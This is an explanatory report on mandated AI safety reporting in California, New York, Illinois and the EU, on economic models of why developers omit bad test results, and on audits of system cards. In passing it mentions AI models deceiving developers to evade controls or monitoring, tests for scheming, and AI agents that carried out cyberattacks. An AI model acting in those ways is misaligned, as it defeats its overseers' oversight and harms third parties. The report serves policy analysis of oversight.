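# Incentives that shape reporting in mandated AI safety audits and system cards

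## What must AI developers report, and who checks it?

The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and they publish reports on the results. This was voluntary until August 2025. Since then the European Union and California have made parts of the practice compulsory. New York and Illinois will do the same in January 2027, and from 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside party. Under most of these rules, the company that stands to lose from a bad result runs the tests, writes the report and hires whoever checks it. Its staff therefore have a reason to leave out failures, and rules about payment, access and publication can make that easier or harder.

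All the documents draw on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A developer's safety framework is the set of rules it publishes on which risks it tests for and what it does when a result crosses a threshold. The developer releases a system card with a model to describe the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A model card is an older and usually shorter form of this document. In a risk report, the developer argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. The report may cover several models, including ones that only the developer's own staff use. An audit report is written by someone outside the developer who has checked whether its claims are true or its practices meet a standard. The outside organisations that do this work are called evaluators, or auditors when they check against a standard.

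### One model, from test to publication

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, before any of the duties below applied, so its testing and reporting were voluntary. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes the testing. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, also tested the model before release, and Apollo Research, a London evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, tested an early version.

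Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set the next steps. Under the version then in force, staff compiled the results on dangerous abilities in an internal capability report. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, then decided how to proceed. If they chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board of directors before release. A copy also went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects part of the board. Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages on release day.

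OpenAI's process was much the same. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and a board committee could review the decision. Outside evaluators took part in testing at both companies, but no rule gave them a say in which results the card would include.

When a model goes through these steps late in 2026, the law requires its developer to report on it. If the developer's staff already use the model internally, the developer must send a summary of the risk assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services. By release day, it must publish a transparency report on its website and, in Europe, send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. No US statute yet in force requires an outside check between testing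 and publication.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the model for the other state laws. It applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on "large" ones, whose revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover a model that discriminates or gives bad medical advice.

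A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. Both large and smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give a website, a contact, the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It would be lawful to report that none did. A system card that contains all this satisfies the duty, so the legislature in effect adopted the industry's own format. It did not require developers to disclose the total number of tests or runs from which they took the results they report.

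The statute forbids any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such a statement about compliance with their own framework. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer accurately reports three favourable results but omits a fourth that was bad, it has said nothing false, but a court would have to decide whether it has said something misleading. The developer could also argue that the good-faith exception applies.

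Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not require them to routinely give that text to the state.

Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services two kinds of report that are not made public. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The second is a report of a "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if someone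 has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. The penalty clause allows at most $1 million per violation and covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes a false statement violates the Act but owes nothing under that clause.

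The bill was once stricter. Its July 2025 draft followed the advice on third-party assessment in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Newsom had convened. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, that draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted text does not require them. A later Assembly analysis lists other late changes, including the good-faith exception, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million, and the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

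### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its audit requirement in a similar way. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit of a developer's safety protocols (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The auditor's summary report would have gone to the state and, with redactions, to the public. State officials would also have had access to unredacted protocols. When she signed the bill, Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and later amendments brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.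 The remaining duties are to file disclosures, publish and follow risk frameworks, and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). Unlike California's law, the Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the office may be able to ask for more detail without a new statute.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. Cooley (2026) identifies the audit requirement as what separates it from the two earlier state laws, though DLA Piper (2026) finds all three very similar in scope and substance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit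 requirement starts on that same date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for compliance. This is narrower than assessing whether the model is dangerous, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. The developer also hires the auditor, as in the client-pays model used in financial accounting. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, that the audit report goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, and that a summary and a redacted version must be public within 30 days. These details come from a vendor's leaflet and deserve less weight than the lawyers' accounts. Latham & Watkins'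 *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 specifies the form of the evidence, which the Act leaves open. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way.

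Under the Code, a developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify the claim that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This unusual requirement limits the developer's ability to pick flattering examples, though the developer still draws the samples. The public gets at most a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

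The Code also requires evaluation by qualified independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A developer may skip it if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for a suitable evaluator early and found none. The first exception relies on the developer's own judgement of the model's safety, which is what an outsider would test.

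The duties in the Act have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Rules for the auditors

California has meanwhile begun to regulate AI auditors. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. The text rules out any requirement that developers hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An audit may still benefit a developer, because a court hearing a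 claim for harm may consider it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

The second law applies to anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law. From 2029 they must register, and they may not audit a company in which they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. According to the legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the audited company; the digest includes no duty to publish it. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit, whereas an earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for twelve months afterward.

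Nine days later, Newsom ordered a review of whether to go further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the review's questions included whether to require embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working inside the developer. The order also moved up the two laws' timetables. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new dates as 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry.

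The review has now recommended that the state set its own baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors, could revoke a licence for lack of independence, and should consider assigning auditors to developers itself. Regulators would receive the findings unredacted, according to the Anadolu Agency report relayed in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. None of these three accounts mentions a rule requiring evaluators to work on site, so the review does not seem to have clearly endorsed embedding them. The recommendations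 are not binding until the legislature acts on them.

The table sets out the main reporting duties that legislators have already enacted.

| Duty | Reader | Public or confidential | Who checks | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework and transparency report | Anyone | Public, redactions allowed | No outside check; Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
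| SB 53: internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential; yearly anonymised incident totals from 2027 | The Office reviews incident reports | As above | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act: framework, disclosures, incident reports | Public and state | Frameworks public | New office in the Department of Financial Services; no audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027 |
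| SB 315: yearly compliance audit | State agency, Attorney General, public | Redacted version and summary public | Auditor whom the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code: model report | AI Office | Confidential; public summary where necessary | AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
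| AB 1405: auditor's report | The audited company | No duty to publish in the digest | Government Operations Agency can investigate the auditor | Removal from the registry | 1 January 2029 |

### Pledges and custom

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is a pledge that no court can enforce, and a signatory that drops its auditor faces embarrassment at most. The EU Code is also a pledge, but a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way of showing that it has obeyed the Act.

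Much of what readers value in a system card is there only by custom. No American statute requires a hundred pages of test results, a trial by a government institute before release, or a chapter on an outside evaluator's findings. SB 53 "encourages" disclosure that matches or exceeds industry best practice but does not require it. A large developer could legally cut its next card down to the statutory summaries.

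### What each reader can do with bad news

Members of the public see the least, and they cannot find out what has been redacted. They can stop buying a developer's products, complain to the press, or ask their representatives for new laws. In California they can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot sue under SB 53.

A regulator sees more, but its power to act on that information varies widely. California can fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue at most $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine it up to $300 million. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. California cannot yet order a shutdown, so its experts proposed that power. A regulator may also act outside the reporting laws. CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks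 that the company's agents had carried out.

None of these laws lists funders as readers of the reports. An investor in a developer, or a foundation that pays for an evaluator's work, gets whatever information its contract entitles it to. But a funder can respond faster than either of the other two groups, because an investor can decline to join the next funding round and a foundation can let a grant lapse without proving a violation. SB 53 mentions investors' interests only to exclude a fall in the value of equity from what counts as damage.

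## Why would a developer that does not lie leave failures out?

Selective disclosure is publishing a report that is true but leaves out unfavourable facts. If readers notice the gap and assume the worst, the developer gains nothing from the omission. Economists have studied this problem since 1981, mostly as it applies to sellers of goods and company managers, and their models give fairly precise conditions under which hiding a result is beneficial.

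### When silence gives the result away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. The buyer can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but he may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three". If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have said so. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. A vague statement never earns the seller more than the truth would, so he states the true number.

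Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates it with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer treats each of them as a 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal their grades. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. This continues until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain. An AI developer with a middling result on a bioweapons test would be in the same position as a student with a 3.0.

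Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a seller who holds several pieces of data and can reveal or conceal each one. He stated that the result requires a seller who can't misreport, information that costs nothing to reveal and check, and a buyer who can verify a claim like "I have reported everything I know". SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk partly meets the first condition. It does not help meet the last, because a developer need not say how many tests it ran.

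If all the conditions held, a law that compels disclosure would be largely unnecessary. Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require a seller to reveal particular facts, and in his model a ban on lying is enough.

### "Not tested" looks the same as "tested and hidden"

When a system card has no result for some test, a reader often can't tell whether the developer ran it, whereas a buyer of apples knows that the seller has counted them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer economists took from this work is that managers can withhold such facts because a silent manager might really not know them. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that it is then a mistake to assume the worst about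 every silent seller, because some have nothing to disclose. A seller with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one of them.

A small example shows how much developers can hide. Suppose a model's safety on some test is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer has a result with probability p. Readers know p, but not whether this developer has a result. They value each model at its expected safety, and the developer wants that value to be as high as possible.

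Suppose developers stay silent whenever their result is below some threshold x. The silent group then has two parts. Developers without a result make up a share 1 − p of all developers, and their models average ½. Developers with a result below x make up a share p·x, and their models average x/2. The average safety of the whole silent group is therefore

S = [(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

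A developer whose result is exactly x must be indifferent between publishing, which earns x, and silence, which earns S. Setting S equal to x and multiplying out gives

p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If half of all developers have a result, the threshold is 0.41, so a developer with a result hides it 41% of the time. If 90% have one, the threshold falls to 0.24. The same formula gives the other columns below.

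| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Threshold for silence (x) | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result | Hidden results as a share of all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 9% |

More testing can at first increase the number of hidden results, because there are more bad results to hide. The number rises as p, the share of developers who have a result, goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and falls after that. Even when p is 0.99, developers hide the worst 9% of results.

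Readers in this model are right on average. At p = 0.5, they estimate a silent model's safety at 0.41, which is the true average for silent models. But they overrate a silent model that scored 0.05 and underrate one whose developer never ran the test, since that model's expected safety is 0.5. That developer would like to prove that it has no result, but it usually can't.

A rule that forces developers to list their tests addresses the cause of the problem by letting readers know that a result exists. For each listed test, p equals 1, the threshold falls to zero, and unravelling starts again, even if the rule doesn't require developers to publish the results. Raising the share of developers with a result from 50% to 90%, while leaving readers unsure whether any given developer has one, would only lower the threshold from 0.41 to 0.24.

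An imperfect list can still help. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, models investors who have some chance of finding out whether a firm has information. As that chance rises, the threshold below which the firm stays silent falls steadily. An outside evaluator who might mention a missing test, or an employee who might leak it, should have a similar effect. A list is much less useful if the developer can put twenty tests under one heading such as "cyber evaluations", or can write the list after seeing the results, which is the argument for specifying the tests in advance.

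### Disclosure costs

Publishing can itself also harm the developer. Details of a failed safeguard may help attackers, a description of a test may help competitors, and an admitted failure may be used in a lawsuit. Smith's slides present the standard model of this, which Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. Readers know that the firm has a result, but publishing it costs the firm a fixed amount c. The firm publishes only results of at least T, where T − c equals the average of all results below T.

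If safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, results below the publication threshold T average T/2, so T is twice the publishing cost c. At a cost of 0.1, the developer leaves out every result below 0.2, and at a cost of 0.5 or more it publishes nothing. Requiring the developer to list its tests can't fix this, because readers already know that it has a result.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines the two problems. With p = 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.52. A complete list of tests would lower it only to 0.20. To lower it further, a law has to reduce the cost of publishing, for example by letting the developer redact the dangerous details, or penalize silence.

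One paper's main argument is that disclosure costs differ between firms and outsiders can't see them, so the fixed cost in the older model is unrealistic. The paper also disputes the common claim that any disclosure cost must lead to some silence. If the worst outcomes are extreme and frequent enough, silent firms look so bad as a group that even firms with poor results pay to disclose. This could apply to AI, where the worst outcomes might be catastrophes. But the model usually has another equilibrium in which some firms stay silent, so it would be rash to rely on fear of the worst case to make developers publish.

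Disclosing good results can also hurt a developer. In the product-market models that Smith reviews, a firm gains by announcing good news that is bad for its rivals, such as a cheaper production method that they can't copy, but tends to keep quiet about good news that also helps them. So if a developer finds an effective safeguard that others could copy from a description, it may publish less about it than readers would like.

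### Picking the best of several runs

The examples so far assume one result per test, but a developer can run a test many times, with different prompts, settings or versions of the model, and a reader may see only one number. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the k most favourable. This does limited harm if the buyer knows N, because she can discount what she sees. Milgrom suggested studying the case where N varies and can't be verified, but left it to others. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), economists who have since studied related problems generally find that unravelling fails when readers don't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

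If a safeguard passes 30% of independent runs, a developer that tests it five times has an 83% chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵). With ten runs, the chance is 97%. After even one pass, the developer can truthfully report that the safeguard passed. Repetition also helps attackers. If each run represents one attempted attack, someone who tries five times has a 99.8% chance of beating this safeguard at least once.

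Readers don't know how many runs the developer chose the reported result from. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a safeguard is strong and passes 90% of runs, or weak and passes 30%. A pass in a single run raises the probability that it is strong from 50% to 75%. A pass that the developer picked from five runs raises it only to 55%, because a weak safeguard would probably also pass at least once in five runs. If the developer reports all five runs, one pass and four failures, the probability drops to about 0.1%. So how much readers should infer from a true report of a pass depends on how many runs there were and how the others went.

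The 83% figure holds only if the runs are independent. If the same weakness makes the safeguard fail every time, repeating the test gains the developer nothing. A developer may also have a good reason to report only the last run. If it finds a failure, repairs the safeguard and tests again, as it should, the final pass describes the product it will release. But readers need the earlier runs to tell this apart from retesting an unchanged safeguard until it passes.

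Developers can also be selective about when they publish. *Not Only What but also When* extends Dye's model to two results that may arrive at different times, with drug trials as an example. A firm deciding whether to publish one result has to consider that it may soon have another. A developer with a mediocre early result may wait in the hope that the next one is better, or that the two look better together.

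A developer that designs its own tests may not need to hide anything. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose, and concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A statement that a model is below a danger threshold is a pass/fail result, and it is the same whether the model was far below the threshold or just under it. The developer can also lower the score through weak elicitation, making little effort to draw out the model's full ability. As a remedy, the paper proposes that a regulator set a higher standard for passing.

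### The incentive not to test

Requiring developers to publish every result they have is meant to stop them from hiding bad ones, but it can also lead them to run fewer tests. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes the paradox that sellers will test and disclose unless the law makes disclosure mandatory.

In the example above, mandatory disclosure can remove the developer's financial reason to test. Suppose an untested model sells at its expected value of 0.5, and the law requires publication of any result. Testing would give the model a value between 0 and 1, but the average would still be 0.5, so the developer would pay for the test and gain nothing on average. Without the law, it could publish a good result and withhold a bad one. At p = 0.5, silence is worth 0.41 and the option to publish a good result adds 0.17 on average, so the developer would pay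 up to 0.17 for the test. If the test cost 0.05, the developer would run it under voluntary disclosure but skip it under mandatory disclosure.

If testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, every developer tests, because it gains from publishing a good result and can withhold a bad one. But readers then know that every developer has a result, and unravelling forces them all to publish. A duty to disclose removes the pressure to test, because readers can now take silence to mean that a developer has no result, and an untested developer no longer looks suspicious.

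Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Testing is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure because it can withhold bad results, and because it would lose sales if it didn't test, since buyers would suspect it of withholding some. A mandate removes both incentives, so fewer firms test. Welfare could be higher under either regime. A mandate gives buyers all the information that firms have, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more, and buyers then hear about more of the good results. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

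In their model, the zero gain in the example above is an extreme case. A firm that learns how risky its product is can adjust its price, so the test is worth something to the firm even if it has to publish the result. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Firms under a mandate therefore still test, but less than would be best for society.

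In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a product's risk is fixed and the firm can only discover it. An AI developer has a further reason to test, because it can retrain its AI model or add a safeguard if it finds a dangerous behaviour, and it might prefer to find the problem before its customers do. The incentive not to test should be strongest where a bad result would be embarrassing and hard to fix, and where the developer could plausibly say it never thought of running the test.

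Skipping a test may also look suspicious. Polinsky and Shavell mention in a footnote that if firms have some idea how risky their products are, buyers will see a decision not to test as a bad sign. AI developers usually have some idea, since their staff watch a model through months of training.

Economists disagree about whether a drop in testing would be a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that a duty to disclose is good policy for sellers. Some information gets the seller a better price without creating any value, so the effort spent gathering it is wasted. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) replied that Shavell's result depends on sellers and buyers knowing equally little beforehand. If owners start out better informed,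 mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome. AI developers are more like these better-informed owners. Tests for dangerous abilities can also prevent harm to outsiders, so little of this testing seems wasteful.

The theory's remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it, but they doubt that it can. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for 30 minutes of exposure to a flame but not for toxic smoke. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps, and new AI abilities would create more each year.

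The EU's AI Act requires evaluation, but SB 53 holds a large developer only to the tests that its own framework promises. A developer that expects to have to publish bad results therefore has a reason to promise fewer tests.

A duty to disclose also works only if somebody can find out what the developer knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. A private auditor has neither power, so they assume that a firm cannot buy a credible certificate that it never ran a test.

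### Where AI developers differ from the sellers in the models

Every economic model described here ranks results on a single scale from bad to good. Grossman allows products to have many characteristics but ranks them by what buyers would pay, so the buyer always knows what the worst case is. An AI test result can be good news for one reader and bad news for another. If an AI model scores very well on questions about virology, a drug company may want to buy it and a regulator may want to restrict it. Neither can assume the worst about a missing score, because they disagree about which score would be worst. And when a system card reports hundreds of results, few readers will notice that one is missing.

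The pressure to disclose also depends on readers being able to reward every small improvement. Earlier work had shown that unravelling can fail when readers choose among only a few actions, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies such readers, including policymakers. Suppose safety scores average 0.5 across models, and a regulator can only approve or block a model, approving it if its expected safety is at least 0.5. If all developers stay silent, the regulator approves every model. A developer with a score of 0.9 gains nothing by publishing it, so the silence of a developer with a score of 0.1 doesn't stand out.

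Many readers aren't sceptical, and a list of tests helps only those who compare it with the results. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) found that a seller is less likely to disclose a product's drawbacks when more of its customers are unaware that there might be any. In the example above, suppose everyone could know that the developer ran the test, but half of the readers don't notice the missing result and value the model at the average of 0.5. The developer then leaves out any result below 0.33. If only a fifth of readers don't notice, it leaves out results below 0.17.

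In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the buyer also suffers the harm and so has a reason to ask about it. But the catastrophes that SB 53 covers would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. A company that uses an AI model to answer customer emails has little reason to pay less because the developer left a bioweapons test out of its report. Market pressure to disclose should therefore be weaker for these risks than for ordinary defects, such as mistakes in arithmetic.

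Other differences make AI developers more candid than the models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in companies' earnings forecasts, which the classical models rule out. Smith suggests that managers disclose bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits over news they held back. Grossman chose a seller who never meets the buyer again to make the temptation to hide as strong as possible, whereas an AI developer deals with the same regulators and customers each time it releases a model.

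Some developers may also want the truth known for its own sake, or because they think a published failure will persuade others to take a danger seriously. Bertomeu and colleagues' model can represent this as a negative disclosure cost. If silence is worth 0.4 to a developer and it sees a benefit of 0.3 in publishing, it will publish any result worth more than 0.1. But readers can't observe the size of that benefit, and it may differ between results, so a developer that is open about one failure may be hiding another that would be more damaging to admit.

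## What do system cards leave out?

Several groups of researchers have compared system cards with lists of what a careful developer could report, and counted the missing items. The studies show which subjects developers skip, how much companies differ, and which missing details stop an outsider from checking a developer's conclusions. The counts can't show how often developers hide bad results because, as in Dye's model, a missing score may be one that the developer withheld or one that never existed.

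### Dangerous abilities

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what seven companies had published about their leading models. It looked for tests in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and scheming, which means deceiving or working against the people in charge of the model. It also graded how much detail each company gave.

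| Developer and model | Length of document | Pages on dangerous abilities | Areas with a reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 122 pages | 36 | 4 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 pages | 16 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | 8 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 pages | 1 | 2, without figures |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 pages | None | 0 |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 pages | None | 0 |
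| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | None | 0 |

Page counts are a crude measure, since a long card can still lack the details that matter. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They marked the company's account of each question-and-answer test of chemical or biological knowledge against a checklist that included the number of questions, the number of runs and the scores of human experts. For most tests, two analysts worked separately, then all three researchers settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

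OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. No company printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's ability, or stated what result would have disproved its conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

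### Social harms and company practices

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 documents that developers had issued at release and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on how well they reported seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label and moderate data. Each source scored 0 on a subject for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a bare result, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62.

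Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They found the outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so a paper on bias was included because it had results on bias. A developer's release document, by contrast, scored 0 on every subject it didn't cover. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much more forthcoming outsiders are. It is better evidence of which subjects outsiders can't cover in developers' place. For example, only 12% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders can't study that subject unless a developer tells them whom it hired and for what.

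Reuel and colleagues also conclude that reporting has declined. Meta scored 3 on bias for Llama 2 in 2023 and 1 for Llama 4 in 2025. Across all developers, the average for environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The overall average is much less steady. It dropped to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, higher than in three of the four quarters of 2023.

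Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has the widest scope. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover training data, the model, its risks and its use. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. But CRFM had made several indicators stricter, and it scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 50. Of the companies that CRFM contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report about their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier.

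*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses a possible conflict of interest of its own, because Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, all scores were final before then, and a co-author reviewed his contributions.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford HAI, attributes the differences in transparency between companies to how much each one chooses to prioritize it, rather than to industry-wide incentives. That may understate the role of customers. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing how they built their models, perhaps because business customers ask about this before they buy.

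### Open models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish AI models. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) used software to check whether the cards of 456,545 usable models there had real text in each section. About 16% had some on evaluation, and 2.2% had some on risks and limitations.

The researchers then analyzed the 7,092 models with enough public information on size and training data. (The abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) After adjustment for team size, popularity and other differences, models with evaluation results had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks, perhaps because careful developers do both.

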